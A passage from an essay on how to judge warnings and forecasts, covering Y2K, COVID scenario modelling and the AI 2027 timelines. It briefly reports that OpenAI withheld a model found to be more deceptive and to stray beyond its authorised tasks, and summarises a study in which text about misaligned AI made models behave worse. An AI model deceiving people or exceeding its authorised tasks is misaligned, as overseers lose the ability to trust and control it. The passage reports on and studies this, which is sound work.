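Defenders reply that the late starters benefited from other people's repairs. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national programmes with World Bank funding, the cost of repairing business software fell from a dollar or two per line of code in 1996 to a few cents, because automated tools improved. Early starters had also found which devices needed attention, so latecomers could skip the rest. Quiggin answers that this does not fit the original story, in which somebody had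 to check vast numbers of individual devices. He adds that if countries could wait for others to do the work, Australia should have waited too.

Italy is also a weaker comparison than Quiggin suggests, because it still spent about half as much as the United States. Figures that Thomas quotes put 1999 spending at about $97 per telephone line (a rough stand-in for the number of computer systems) in Italy and $195 in the United States. Bulgaria suits Quiggin's purpose better. The Center puts its spending at $2 per line, against $318 in Sweden, and reports no significant difference in outcomes between early and late starters.

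In the invented example, belief in a real danger fell to 15% when neither the prepared country nor the unprepared one had a disaster, assuming an unprepared country escapes a real danger only 20% of the time. If borrowed repairs raise that chance to 60%, belief falls only to about 35%. Both sides accept that the unprepared countries were fine, but they disagree about how much other people's work protected them.

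Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, had already noticed the comparison when he finished *The Millennium Bug* (1999), three weeks before the New Year. In it he recalls that British companies were spending fortunes while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing about similar equipment: "they could not both be right!" His university then checked the systems of its many departments and colleges. Some would have failed, including door locks and burglar alarms, but he found none that would have caused a catastrophe if ignored until January. A broken electronic lock, for instance, could be replaced with a metal one in half an hour. But Cambridge's own efforts achieved little partly because manufacturers had already made the important repairs, supplying patches for expensive equipment such as scanners.

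The Y2K warnings therefore seem to have been right about some systems and wrong about others. The reactor's computers and the hospital program did need repairs. The alarms about small businesses and about chips built into machinery look mistaken. The Senate committee reports that projections of the failure rate for such chips fell from 2–3% to 0.001% after tests in late 1999. That fall came from a better estimate of how many chips were faulty in the first place, not from repairs. Even Thomas, who regards the repairs as a major success, grants that suppliers, consultants and headline-seekers had exaggerated the threat.

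### Can anything refute such a warning?

Quiggin's more general objection is that, before 2000, people who recommended waiting for failures risked blame if something broke, while those who recommended repairing everything were safe, because they could always attribute a quiet outcome to the repairs. In *Y2K*, a later blog post, he recalls that on the day "everyone claimed victory". Even some who had predicted the end of the world suggested that the system really had collapsed and that the authorities were hiding it.

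A warning cannot be tested if a disaster would count as proof that it was right and the absence of one would count as proof that it worked. Authors can partly solve this problem by stating in advance which actions would avert the harm and how large those actions would have to be. Report 9 did this by listing the measures and running the model with and without them. The size matters because people nearly always take some precautions. Every large AI company does some safety work, so an author who writes only that "safety work" might avert an AI disaster can claim success whatever the outcome.

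Authors can also name early signs that should appear before precautions have taken effect, or in places that take no precautions. For Y2K, the consultancy Gartner estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, because many systems process dates some months ahead. Quiggin reasons that 2000 should then have had about twice as many failures as 1999, and since no critical failures were reported in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was none. His argument is slightly overstated, because many organisations had already made repairs by then, and some failures did occur. In the last days of December, card machines in British shops that looked four working days ahead were rejecting valid cards. But the estimate gave people something to check while they could still change their plans.

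Anderson did change his mind. In July 1998 he told a Cambridge seminar that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours, and a 20% chance of no measurable damage to the economy. By December 1999 he had the results of the university's checks, and several dates on which others had predicted widespread failures had passed without incident, so he announced that few of the coming failures would matter much. If he had waited until January, anyone could have replied that the repairs had prevented serious failures.

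### Late milestones and withheld models

AI scenarios predict dates as well as harms, and the defence that the warning worked applies differently to each. Safety measures may avert a harm, but a milestone such as the automation of coding comes late only if the technology is harder than the author thought or if something slows development. Kokotajlo gave even odds of reaching that milestone by November 2027, on the condition that development goes as fast as it can. If nobody slows development and the milestone still hasn't been reached by then, the outcome counts against his forecast, though only mildly, since he gave it 50%. He could not say that the warning had worked, because nothing he warned of would have changed. A chip shortage or a collapse in investment would be a better excuse, but the warning would deserve no credit for either.

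The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. If the next year passes without a serious accident involving OpenAI's models, people who had warned about deceptive AI could say that OpenAI prevented one by taking the danger seriously. Sceptics could answer that the tests had stopped a model that would have done no harm.

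The decision passes the first part of the test, since OpenAI did not release the model to the public. Whether withholding it could have averted an accident depends on whether the model would have behaved in ordinary use as it did in the tests, and how much damage that would have done. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing what the model did and running it under realistic but contained conditions, much as the Swedish utility set its reactor's clock forward. A competitor's release of a model with similar test results would provide a comparison. Without such evidence, the case belongs in the middle row of the table. A cancelled release is also a weak excuse for a late milestone, because a company can keep developing models that it does not sell.

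### Could the story bring the disaster about?

Some critics make the opposite charge, that scenarios about an AI race encourage one. In AI 2027, the United States competes with China throughout, and a reader may conclude that losing would be worse than going too fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues deny in a footnote that they are trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope their story does not come true, but it could still have effects they did not want.

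The evidence for such an effect is thin. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A critic can take this as proof that the race was what Vance remembered, but one could also be encouraged that he did not dismiss the idea of a pause. American officials had worried about competition with China for years before AI 2027, so Vance might well have given the same answer without reading it.

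There is better evidence for another route, through the AI itself. Language models learn from text that includes stories in which AI turns against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. The models behaved worse when trained on more synthetic documents about misaligned AI, and their misalignment score fell from 45% to 9% when more documents about well-behaved AI were added. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

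This controlled experiment is good evidence that such text can affect a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence against publishing any particular scenario. Tice and colleagues increased the share of these documents, whereas a single published story is a tiny part of a large model's training data, and the biggest commercial models are far larger than theirs. The result also suggests that developers can counter the effect by adding text about well-behaved AI, without anyone having to stop publishing warnings.

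If a race or a misaligned AI does arrive as described, the authors should not automatically get full credit for foresight, because their story may have helped cause it. A critic who claims that it did should meet the same test as someone who claims that a warning prevented a disaster. The critic should be able to show that people or models acted differently because of the story, that this could have produced the outcome, and ideally that governments or models less exposed to the story behaved better.

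### If nobody survives to keep score

Extinction raises a problem that neither COVID nor Y2K did. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a short online essay, imagines two civilisations that face asteroids. One watches for them and deflects them, and judges its strategy a success. The other does nothing. It also judges its strategy a success as long as no asteroid hits, and if one does, nobody is left to judge. Neglect therefore looks safer to survivors than it is.

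Suppose each of the 200 imagined cases from earlier is a civilisation that takes no precautions against a danger which, if real, kills everyone 80% of the time. Eighty civilisations die out and 120 survive. Among the survivors, the warning of extinction proved false in all 120 cases. So it means little that every past prediction of human extinction has failed, because people could truthfully say this however dangerous their history had been.

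Survival is some evidence that the danger was not real. Only 20 of the 120 surviving civilisations faced a real danger, so a survivor who started with a 50% probability that the danger was real is right to lower it to 17%, but wrong to lower it to zero because the record contains no disasters.

This argument also applies only to the final event, extinction. If AGI is merely late, people will be alive to notice. AI 2027 places the automation of coding and the signs of misalignment well before extinction, so people could check both predictions and still act to change what follows.

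## How much of a miss comes from the assumptions and how much from the model?

A late milestone or a death toll far below its projection is easy to notice but harder to explain. Real conditions may have differed from the assumed ones (*scenario deviation*). Or the model may have been wrong about what follows from the assumed conditions, and would have missed even if they had all held (*model miscalibration*). Usually both happen at once, as they may have in Sweden, so a full explanation has to quantify how much each contributed.

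In *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, the disease modellers Emily Howerton and Justin Lessler do this with a short sum:

observed deviation = model calibration error + scenario specification error

The sum needs three numbers. Let P be the projection, A the actual outcome, and T the true outcome under the assumed conditions, meaning what would have happened if they had held. Then:

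P − A = (P − T) + (T − A)

P − T is the part of the miss that comes from the model, and T − A is the part that comes from the change in conditions. Scenario deviation is the difference in conditions itself, such as ten percentage points of vaccine coverage, while scenario specification error is the effect of that difference on the outcome, such as 8,000 hospital admissions. The equation can't be used to find T, because T cancels out and the equation is true for any value of T.

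### Two invented cases

Suppose a health department asks how many people a winter epidemic will put in hospital if 30% of the population is vaccinated, and how many if 50% is. That winter, 40% actually get the vaccine, and hospitals admit 28,000 people.

| | Low vaccination (30%) | High vaccination (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection (P) | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| True outcome at that coverage (T) | 36,000 | 20,000 |
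| Actual outcome (A) | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Observed deviation (P − A) | 12,000 | −3,000 |
| Model calibration error (P − T) | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Scenario specification error (T − A) | 8,000 | −8,000 |

The low-vaccination projection was far too high. It missed by 12,000, of which 8,000 arose because more people got vaccinated than the scenario assumed and 4,000 came from the model. A critic who blamed the whole gap on the model would make its error look three times as large as it was.

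Under high vaccination, the projection was only 3,000 admissions too low because two larger errors partly cancelled. The model overestimated admissions by 5,000, but fewer people got vaccinated than the scenario assumed, which by itself would have made the projection 8,000 too low. The model did worse here than under low vaccination. It was 25% too high for a world with 50% coverage, against 11% too high for a world with 30%. Howerton and Lessler suggest adding the absolute values of the two errors so that they can't cancel. That gives 12,000 for low vaccination and 13,000 for high vaccination, so the high-vaccination projection has the larger total error even though it came closer to the actual number of admissions.

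In real life nobody can fill in the row for T, because the country has only one winter, at 40% coverage. People still argue about Report 9 because its T is also unknown, and each side assumes a value, usually without saying so. Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths in an unchecked epidemic, about 350,000 more than Britain's official count. If such an epidemic would really have killed 510,000 people, the change in conditions explains the whole difference. If it would have killed 300,000, the model was 210,000 too high. If it would have killed more than 510,000, as the Edinburgh team's rerun suggests, the model was too low.

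Modellers can rerun a model with the actual vaccination coverage, but they can't observe the same winter at any other coverage, so a rerun reveals the model's error only at the actual one. Suppose the model in the table gives 32,500 admissions at the actual coverage of 40%. That is 4,500 too high, close to its errors at 30% and 50%. A cruder model that ignores vaccination and gives 32,500 at any coverage would have the same error at 40%, but it would be 3,500 too low at 30% and 12,500 too high at 50%.

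The difference would matter to a government deciding whether to pay for a vaccination campaign. Raising coverage from 30% to 50% would actually prevent 16,000 admissions. The model in the table gives 15,000, so it is a good guide to this decision even though all its totals are too high. In the cruder model, the campaign achieves nothing. The government couldn't distinguish the two models using last winter's figures.

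### Three ways to estimate the missing number

The simplest way around the problem is to grade only scenarios whose conditions came close to what happened, and to ignore the remaining difference. This requires deciding how close is close enough. In the invented winter, a limit of five percentage points of coverage excludes both scenarios, while a limit of ten includes both. With the limit of ten, the grader reports model errors of 12,000 and −3,000 when the true errors are 4,000 and 5,000.

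With many places to compare, such as the American states, a researcher can instead estimate how the model's error changes with vaccine coverage. The modellers rerun their model for each state at the coverage it actually reached, then subtract the actual outcome to get the error. If the model is 2,000 too high in states with 35% coverage and 3,000 too high in states with 45%, a straight line gives errors of 1,500 at 30% and 3,500 at 50%. The method depends on modellers rerunning their model honestly when they already know the outcome and want to look good. Howerton and Lessler suggest that modellers build a simple stand-in for their model beforehand, which gives the model's projection at any coverage and leaves them nothing to adjust afterwards.

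A researcher can also estimate T without the model, by fitting a curve to actual admissions against coverage across the states and reading off what each state would probably have seen at 30% or 50% coverage. That estimate can then be compared with the projection. Climate scientists have used a similar approach to check old temperature projections. It doesn't require rerunning the model, but states with high coverage may differ in other ways. If their residents are also more cautious, some of the effect of caution will look like an effect of the vaccine. Unlike a proper epidemic model, a simple curve may also miss herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that an epidemic shrinks by itself.

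Howerton and Lessler tried all three methods on simulated epidemics, where they could calculate T. They created 50 places, each with its own R0 (between 2 and 3) and vaccine coverage (between 30% and 50%), and computed the true size of each epidemic with a standard model. Then they made a set of faulty models by giving R0 and one other setting slightly wrong values, and used each model to project the epidemics at 30% and 50% coverage.

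Grading only the closest scenario gave biased estimates of model error at both levels of coverage, and the bias was worse in places where actual coverage was further from the assumed figure. Fitting the errors did best. In 14 of 20 combinations of model and scenario, a statistical test could not distinguish its estimate of the spread of errors across the 50 places from the true spread. Fitting the outcomes passed this test in 10 of 20, and only because the researchers supplied every place's true R0. Without it, the estimated spread was too wide.

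These results are modest for an easy test, in which the data were perfect and the faulty models had almost the right structure. Fitting the errors passed more often, but Howerton and Lessler still recommend fitting the outcomes in most real cases. Their main reason is that the simulation assumed modellers would rerun their models honestly, and real modellers may not. A mistake in the fitted outcomes also shifts every model's error by the same amount, so the differences between models don't change.

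### A real test: the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

The most thorough grading of COVID scenarios used the weakest of these methods. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examined 14 rounds of projections that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths between three months and a year ahead. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two settings for each of two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less contagious variant.

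The evaluation first checked the scenarios' assumptions against later data. This was possible for 19 of the 28 uncertainties, and in 14 of those reality fell between the hub's two settings. New variants were a bigger problem. In half of the rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Omicron spread so quickly that the hub cancelled another round before publishing it.

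To grade the models, Howerton and colleagues excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant had taken over. For each remaining week, they kept only the scenario closest to reality, or two where they could not choose. This left 292 weeks and 31% of all the combinations of scenario and week. The hub's combined projection gave a range that should have contained the actual number 95% of the time, but did so about 79% of the time. They call this "near target levels" in the abstract, which is generous, since the range missed about one time in five instead of one in 20. The typical single team's range contained the actual number only about 40% of the time, so combining the teams corrected much of their overconfidence.

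If the models were good and the chosen scenarios were the closest to reality, those scenarios should also have produced the best projections. They did in 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. In the other 18, less realistic assumptions did better, much as the invented projection of 25,000 beat the one of 40,000. Howerton and colleagues take this as a sign that the hub was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. They may also have picked the wrong scenario in some rounds, because they had no data for judging assumptions about distancing rules.

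The hub's projections for the first Omicron wave were among its best. Its scenarios drew on early data from South Africa, the kind of evidence that SAGE had dismissed in Britain, and for every uncertainty the true value fell between the values the scenarios assumed. Its projections of cases and hospital admissions up to three months ahead were more accurate than other teams' four-week forecasts.

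Projections for the Delta wave of summer 2021 missed its timing and size and scored worse than in any other period. This miss is harder to explain, because the scenarios in both rounds that dealt with Delta had covered how contagious it was, and in one round they also had vaccine uptake right. Howerton and colleagues suspect, among other causes, that protection from vaccines wore off faster than expected and that people had relaxed during the early-summer lull.

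Fading protection was not one of the uncertainties that the scenarios varied, so the teams had to make their own assumptions about it. The miss counts as scenario deviation if we treat those assumptions as conditions that failed to hold, or as model miscalibration if we treat them as part of the models. Howerton and Lessler accept either choice, but they want modellers to make it before the results are in, because it moves error from one category to the other without changing any observation.

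Listing the condition does not fully solve the problem. A later round specified how long immunity would last, and its assumptions agreed with subsequent research, but its projections were still poor. The scenario did not specify exactly how immunity would decline, and some models gave very different results depending on the shape of that decline.

### What carries over to AI

Fitting errors or outcomes requires many places with different conditions, which AI scenarios lack. They mostly cover the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems anywhere, and there is only one frontier. A condition such as "no deliberate slowdown of AI development" tends to hold or fail for the whole industry at once. Companies are the nearest equivalent to American states, but only a handful work at the frontier, and they are not independent cases because they copy each other's methods.

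Grading the closest scenario is sometimes easier for AI than it was for COVID. People who write dated AI scenarios often assume that development continues without a deliberate slowdown, and that has roughly held so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, could therefore compare their scenario directly with events. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

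Rerunning the model with the conditions that actually occurred gives another way to split the gap. Call the rerun's output R. Then P − A = (P − R) + (R − A), and unlike T, R can be calculated. In the low-vaccination case, 12,000 = 7,500 + 4,500. The 7,500 is the model's estimate of the effect of the changed conditions, and the 4,500 is the model's error under the actual conditions.

As the cruder vaccination model showed, a model with a small error for what actually happened isn't necessarily reliable about what would have happened under other conditions. That is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what a treaty or a pause would achieve. It matters less for a date that the authors calculated by assuming nobody slows down, if that assumption turns out to be correct.

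A rerun requires a published model with inputs that people can change. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no such model for the Sable story, so it can't be rerun. The AI Futures Project does publish its models, and outsiders have examined them. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, criticized in detail the calculations behind the scenario's dates. Lifland then accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes to the write-up.

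### An outcome with less than a 4% chance

In November 2026, findings from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, provided a hard test of the AI Futures Project's current model. METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

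Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone must then have been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in proportional terms, its share is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7.) They had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

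They treat this as a failure of the model and list several hypotheses about what went wrong, but could not reach strong conclusions. One clue comes from an earlier revision, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which had put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027. A large part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, and this speedup later turned out higher than expected. In August, after adding new methods, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident".

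Before dividing the miss between model and conditions, we need to ask how certain the outcome is. Epidemiologists argued about death counts, but the outcome here is much less certain. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

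An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the August model was sound, with a 4% chance of such a speed-up, or that it badly underestimated AI's help and the real chance was 30%. If the speed-up certainly happened, the probability that the model was sound falls from 50% to about 12%. Now suppose the only evidence is a study of this kind, which reports a large speed-up 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. Such a report is 22% likely if the model was sound and 38% likely if it wasn't, so the probability that the model was sound falls only to about 37%.

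Lifland and colleagues stated one condition in August, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A failure of that condition can't explain the miss, because it would have made progress slower than projected rather than faster. The other conditions that could have changed are the model's inputs, such as computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration.

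Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR did not rule out experimental computing power, which researchers use to try out ideas. He thinks it almost certainly grew faster than usual, because a company whose researchers have become more productive will want them to run more experiments. Using another researcher's model, he calculates that growth at twice the usual rate would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no additional help from AI.

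That is a fair point, but it defends the August model only if the total acceleration was smaller than METR's main estimate. Dividing 2 by 1.24 leaves about 1.6 for AI and everything else, which is still close to the figure that surprised the AI Futures Project. If the total was 1.4, the same division leaves only 1.13, and that may not have been surprising.

Tadepalli has separate reasons to suspect that AI's contribution was small. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest models instead of an older one, the typical answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times in their work and 1.10 to 1.12 times in overall progress, though he expects the true effect was somewhat larger. By contrast, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI sped up their own work by as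 much as 12 times.

Others have compared the AI companies with each other, which is a rough version of fitting outcomes across places. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, responds to METR's report by pointing out that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in speed, once, in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models then, which work through a problem at length before answering, and coding agents were still too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's doubling began in late 2025 and may have come from the same change in training methods, a year later.

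If so, the 1.7 overstates AI's effect by including something that researchers did, and the event that the model gave a less than 4% chance did not occur. But two companies are too few for a firm comparison, and METR already partly agrees. According to Lorica, METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025, and it attributes only the current acceleration mainly to AI. So the start of Anthropic's doubling is weak evidence about what was driving it a year later.

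The dispute matters to whether Anthropic has reached the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the cause must plausibly be AI automating the work rather than more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If Tadepalli is right about experiments, the case for this conclusion is weaker.

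He also raises, without meaning to, the same question that came up about fading immunity during the Delta wave. If Anthropic ran more experiments *because* AI had made its researchers more productive, is the additional computing power a changed condition or a consequence of AI that the model should have predicted? A model of how AI speeds up AI research should include how companies respond to that speedup. On that view, much of the growth in experiments that Tadepalli describes would count as model error too.

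The AI Futures Project has used its model to look for the cause of the miss, but its method cannot show whether the assumptions or the model were at fault. Lifland and colleagues left the model unchanged and selected the simulated histories in which AI's speed-up reached 1.7 by November 2026. This is a reasonable way to make new forecasts if the model is basically right, but it does not test whether the model is right, because the selection guarantees a match with an outcome that was unlikely under the model.

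A better test would keep the August version of the model unchanged, enter Anthropic's actual figures for staff and computing power, and see what probability it then gives to a speed-up of 1.7. If the probability rises from under 4% to, say, 30%, the inputs explain much of the surprise. If it hardly changes, the problem is in the model or in METR's estimate. The present speed-up in coding needs special care, because Lifland and colleagues use it to set part of the model, and staff estimates of it vary so widely that someone choosing a value afterwards could get almost any result.

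Outsiders can't run this test because they don't know how much computing power Anthropic devotes to experiments. Anthropic could run it, or let METR run it, and publish only the resulting probability, which would reveal very little about how Anthropic builds its models.

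## How did AI 2027 come to be read as a prediction for 2027?

Many people had dismissed the AI Futures Project's scenario a year before the speed-up that surprised the group in November 2026. In November 2025, Kokotajlo remarked that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in AI 2027. Critics took this as an admission that his prediction had failed, although 2027 was still more than a year away.

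People forgot a probability when they recalled AI 2027, rather than a condition as they had with Report 9. Kokotajlo and colleagues had thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but many readers remembered them as being sure it would arrive that year.

### What the team claimed in April 2025

Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy in AI 2027. They wrote that "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" would let people judge years later who had been right. Their launch announcement, AI Futures Project's *Our first project*, called the story a "scenario forecast". In Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (May 2025), Kokotajlo said that AI 2027 was "a forecast, but it's not a recommendation".

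AI 2027 did say that it depicted only one of many possible futures. But that caveat is a better excuse for getting details wrong than for getting the pace wrong, and it doesn't make the story purely hypothetical.

The AI 2027 team was unsure of the date. Co-author Scott Alexander subtitled *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really thought things would move so fast. During the writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, had slipped from 2027 to 2028, and the other team members had later medians. Alexander said they left the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that year the most likely, and because changing it "would be annoying".

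He suggested reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a 20% chance that things would go at least that fast. A reader who took this seriously would have expected events to move more slowly than in the scenario. When Kokotajlo reported in November that they had, he was describing the outcome his team had already thought more likely.

Within weeks of AI 2027's release, *Thoughts on AI 2027* argued that the scenario's timeline would run late. The piece is by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, but it does not speak for the institute. It argues that Kokotajlo and colleagues built their story by asking at each step what would most plausibly happen next, and that plans made this way leave too little time for delays, because a war over Taiwan or a burst of regulation can delay AI by more than any lucky breakthrough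 can speed it up.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose reaching superintelligence takes eight stages, each with a 25% chance of a four-month delay. The history with no delays has a 10% chance of happening. It is three times as likely as any particular history with one delay, so an author who wants the single most likely story would choose it. But there is a 90% chance of at least one delay, and the average total delay is eight months.

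The MIRI researcher therefore expected people to look back on AI 2027 and think it was too fast, and wished the team had said so somewhere more visible than a footnote.

### "Officially postponed"

The New York Times ran Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo on 15 May 2025 under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Early in the conversation Kokotajlo said that he was now guessing 2028, but anyone who saw only the headline missed that correction. Correct accounts of Report 9 had been just as easy to find in March 2020. But Report 9 did not have the figure of 510,000 in its title, whereas AI 2027 has the year in its title.

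In a November remark that AI Futures Project reprints, Kokotajlo said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. His team's forecast dates, already later than 2027 at publication, were now a bit later still. When people asked, he said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, treated this as an official announcement. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027" and reported that Sriram Krishnan, then a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon responded to Kokotajlo with "bro what". The AI news site Transformer included the episode in its review of the year, *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025), and remarked that the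 scenario's title had "suggested a clear takeaway".

Marcus was right that progress was slower than in AI 2027 and that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. When the story came out, Marcus also wrote that the future would almost certainly not go exactly as it described. That is true of every detailed story, and the team would have agreed.

Marcus's new conclusion does not follow from his evidence. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to about 2030, which makes 2027 less likely but does not rule it out. A few months later, Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%. Marcus went on to say that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, "and never was". He may have had other grounds for this, but a two-year shift in Kokotajlo's median can't establish it.

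Marcus also argued that the American government had built its policy around a fantasy. He offered little evidence for this beyond the scenario's popularity on podcasts and some similar talking points in Washington. Vice President Vance had read AI 2027, as Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports, but that doesn't mean he based policy on it. Any official who adopted a policy that made sense only if AGI came in 2027 was ignoring the team's own estimate that a later date was more likely.

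A better complaint, which appeared in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, was that the team pushed its dates back every time it discussed them, from 2027 to 2028, then 2029, then 2030. Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction should have anticipated the later revisions and made the whole change at once.

Some of this drift is harmless, because the median of a forecast moves later whenever time passes without the event happening. But the effect is small here. Suppose Kokotajlo had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving between April 2025 and January 2026. When it didn't arrive, his new median would have been the 52.5th percentile of his old forecast, perhaps a few months later than his old median. His median actually moved by about two and a half years, so he had also learned something that counted against his earlier view of the pace of progress, or against his model.

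Still, three moves in the same direction are weak evidence of bias. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, three in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time. Over a longer period, Kokotajlo had mostly moved the other way, toward earlier dates. According to AI Futures Project, his median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022.

TheBlaze had accused Ferguson of revising his estimates when he had only switched to a different scenario. Kokotajlo did revise his estimates, but his critics exaggerated the change. Ferguson's critics could at least point to the actual number of deaths, whereas Marcus was comparing one of Kokotajlo's forecasts with a later one.

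### What the newspapers compared

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), released at the end of December 2025, stated in its first paragraph that the group's model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before. Newspapers noticed within days. The Guardian's story, reprinted in part by the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began by saying Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer".

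AI Futures Project responded with a list of errors in the press coverage. It accused the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror of implying that the team had been confident of 2027. It mainly objected that several papers, including the Guardian, the Independent and the Washington Post, had compared the old mode with a new median or something close to one. The table shows how this comparison affects the apparent change in Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts.

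| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3.5 years |

Several papers also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. The group's website opened with a prediction calculated from Lifland's settings, as a note beside the graph explained, but journalists assumed the figures came from Kokotajlo, who was better known. Since Lifland expected every milestone later than Kokotajlo did, this made the retreat look even longer. Spiked had made a cruder version of the same mistake when it blamed Ferguson for the Uppsala team's projection. Lifland had at least written AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, while the Uppsala researchers were strangers to Ferguson.

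The corrections are fair, but the newspapers' mistake was partly understandable. The group itself had described the change in its model as a delay of three to five years. Its forecasts had changed by less, because Kokotajlo and Lifland adjust the model's output. Lifland's forecast for the automation of coding, for instance, was about a year and a half later than the new model's, and his forecast for AGI was a year and a half earlier. To report the change correctly, a journalist had to keep track of two people, two models and several milestones, and to distinguish a model's output from its makers' opinions. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's numbers first.

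AI 2027 did not add a note to its foreword about the mode (the single most likely year) until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Ferguson posted his clarification the day after he gave evidence to MPs, but that did not prevent misreading either.

### The dates move back

The newspapers' reports of a retreat were out of date by spring. The table gives the two men's medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the group reported only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

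| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begun) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. Much of it came from METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for coding tasks from five and a half months to four. If ten doublings remain, this brings the forecast forward by 15 months. He also lowered the horizon he thought an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, from three years to one. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months at the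 new rate.

The first of these revisions is based largely on data, while the second is a judgement Kokotajlo made because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Coding agents had also become a large business. Anthropic's reached annual revenue of more than 2.5 billion dollars nine months after its release.

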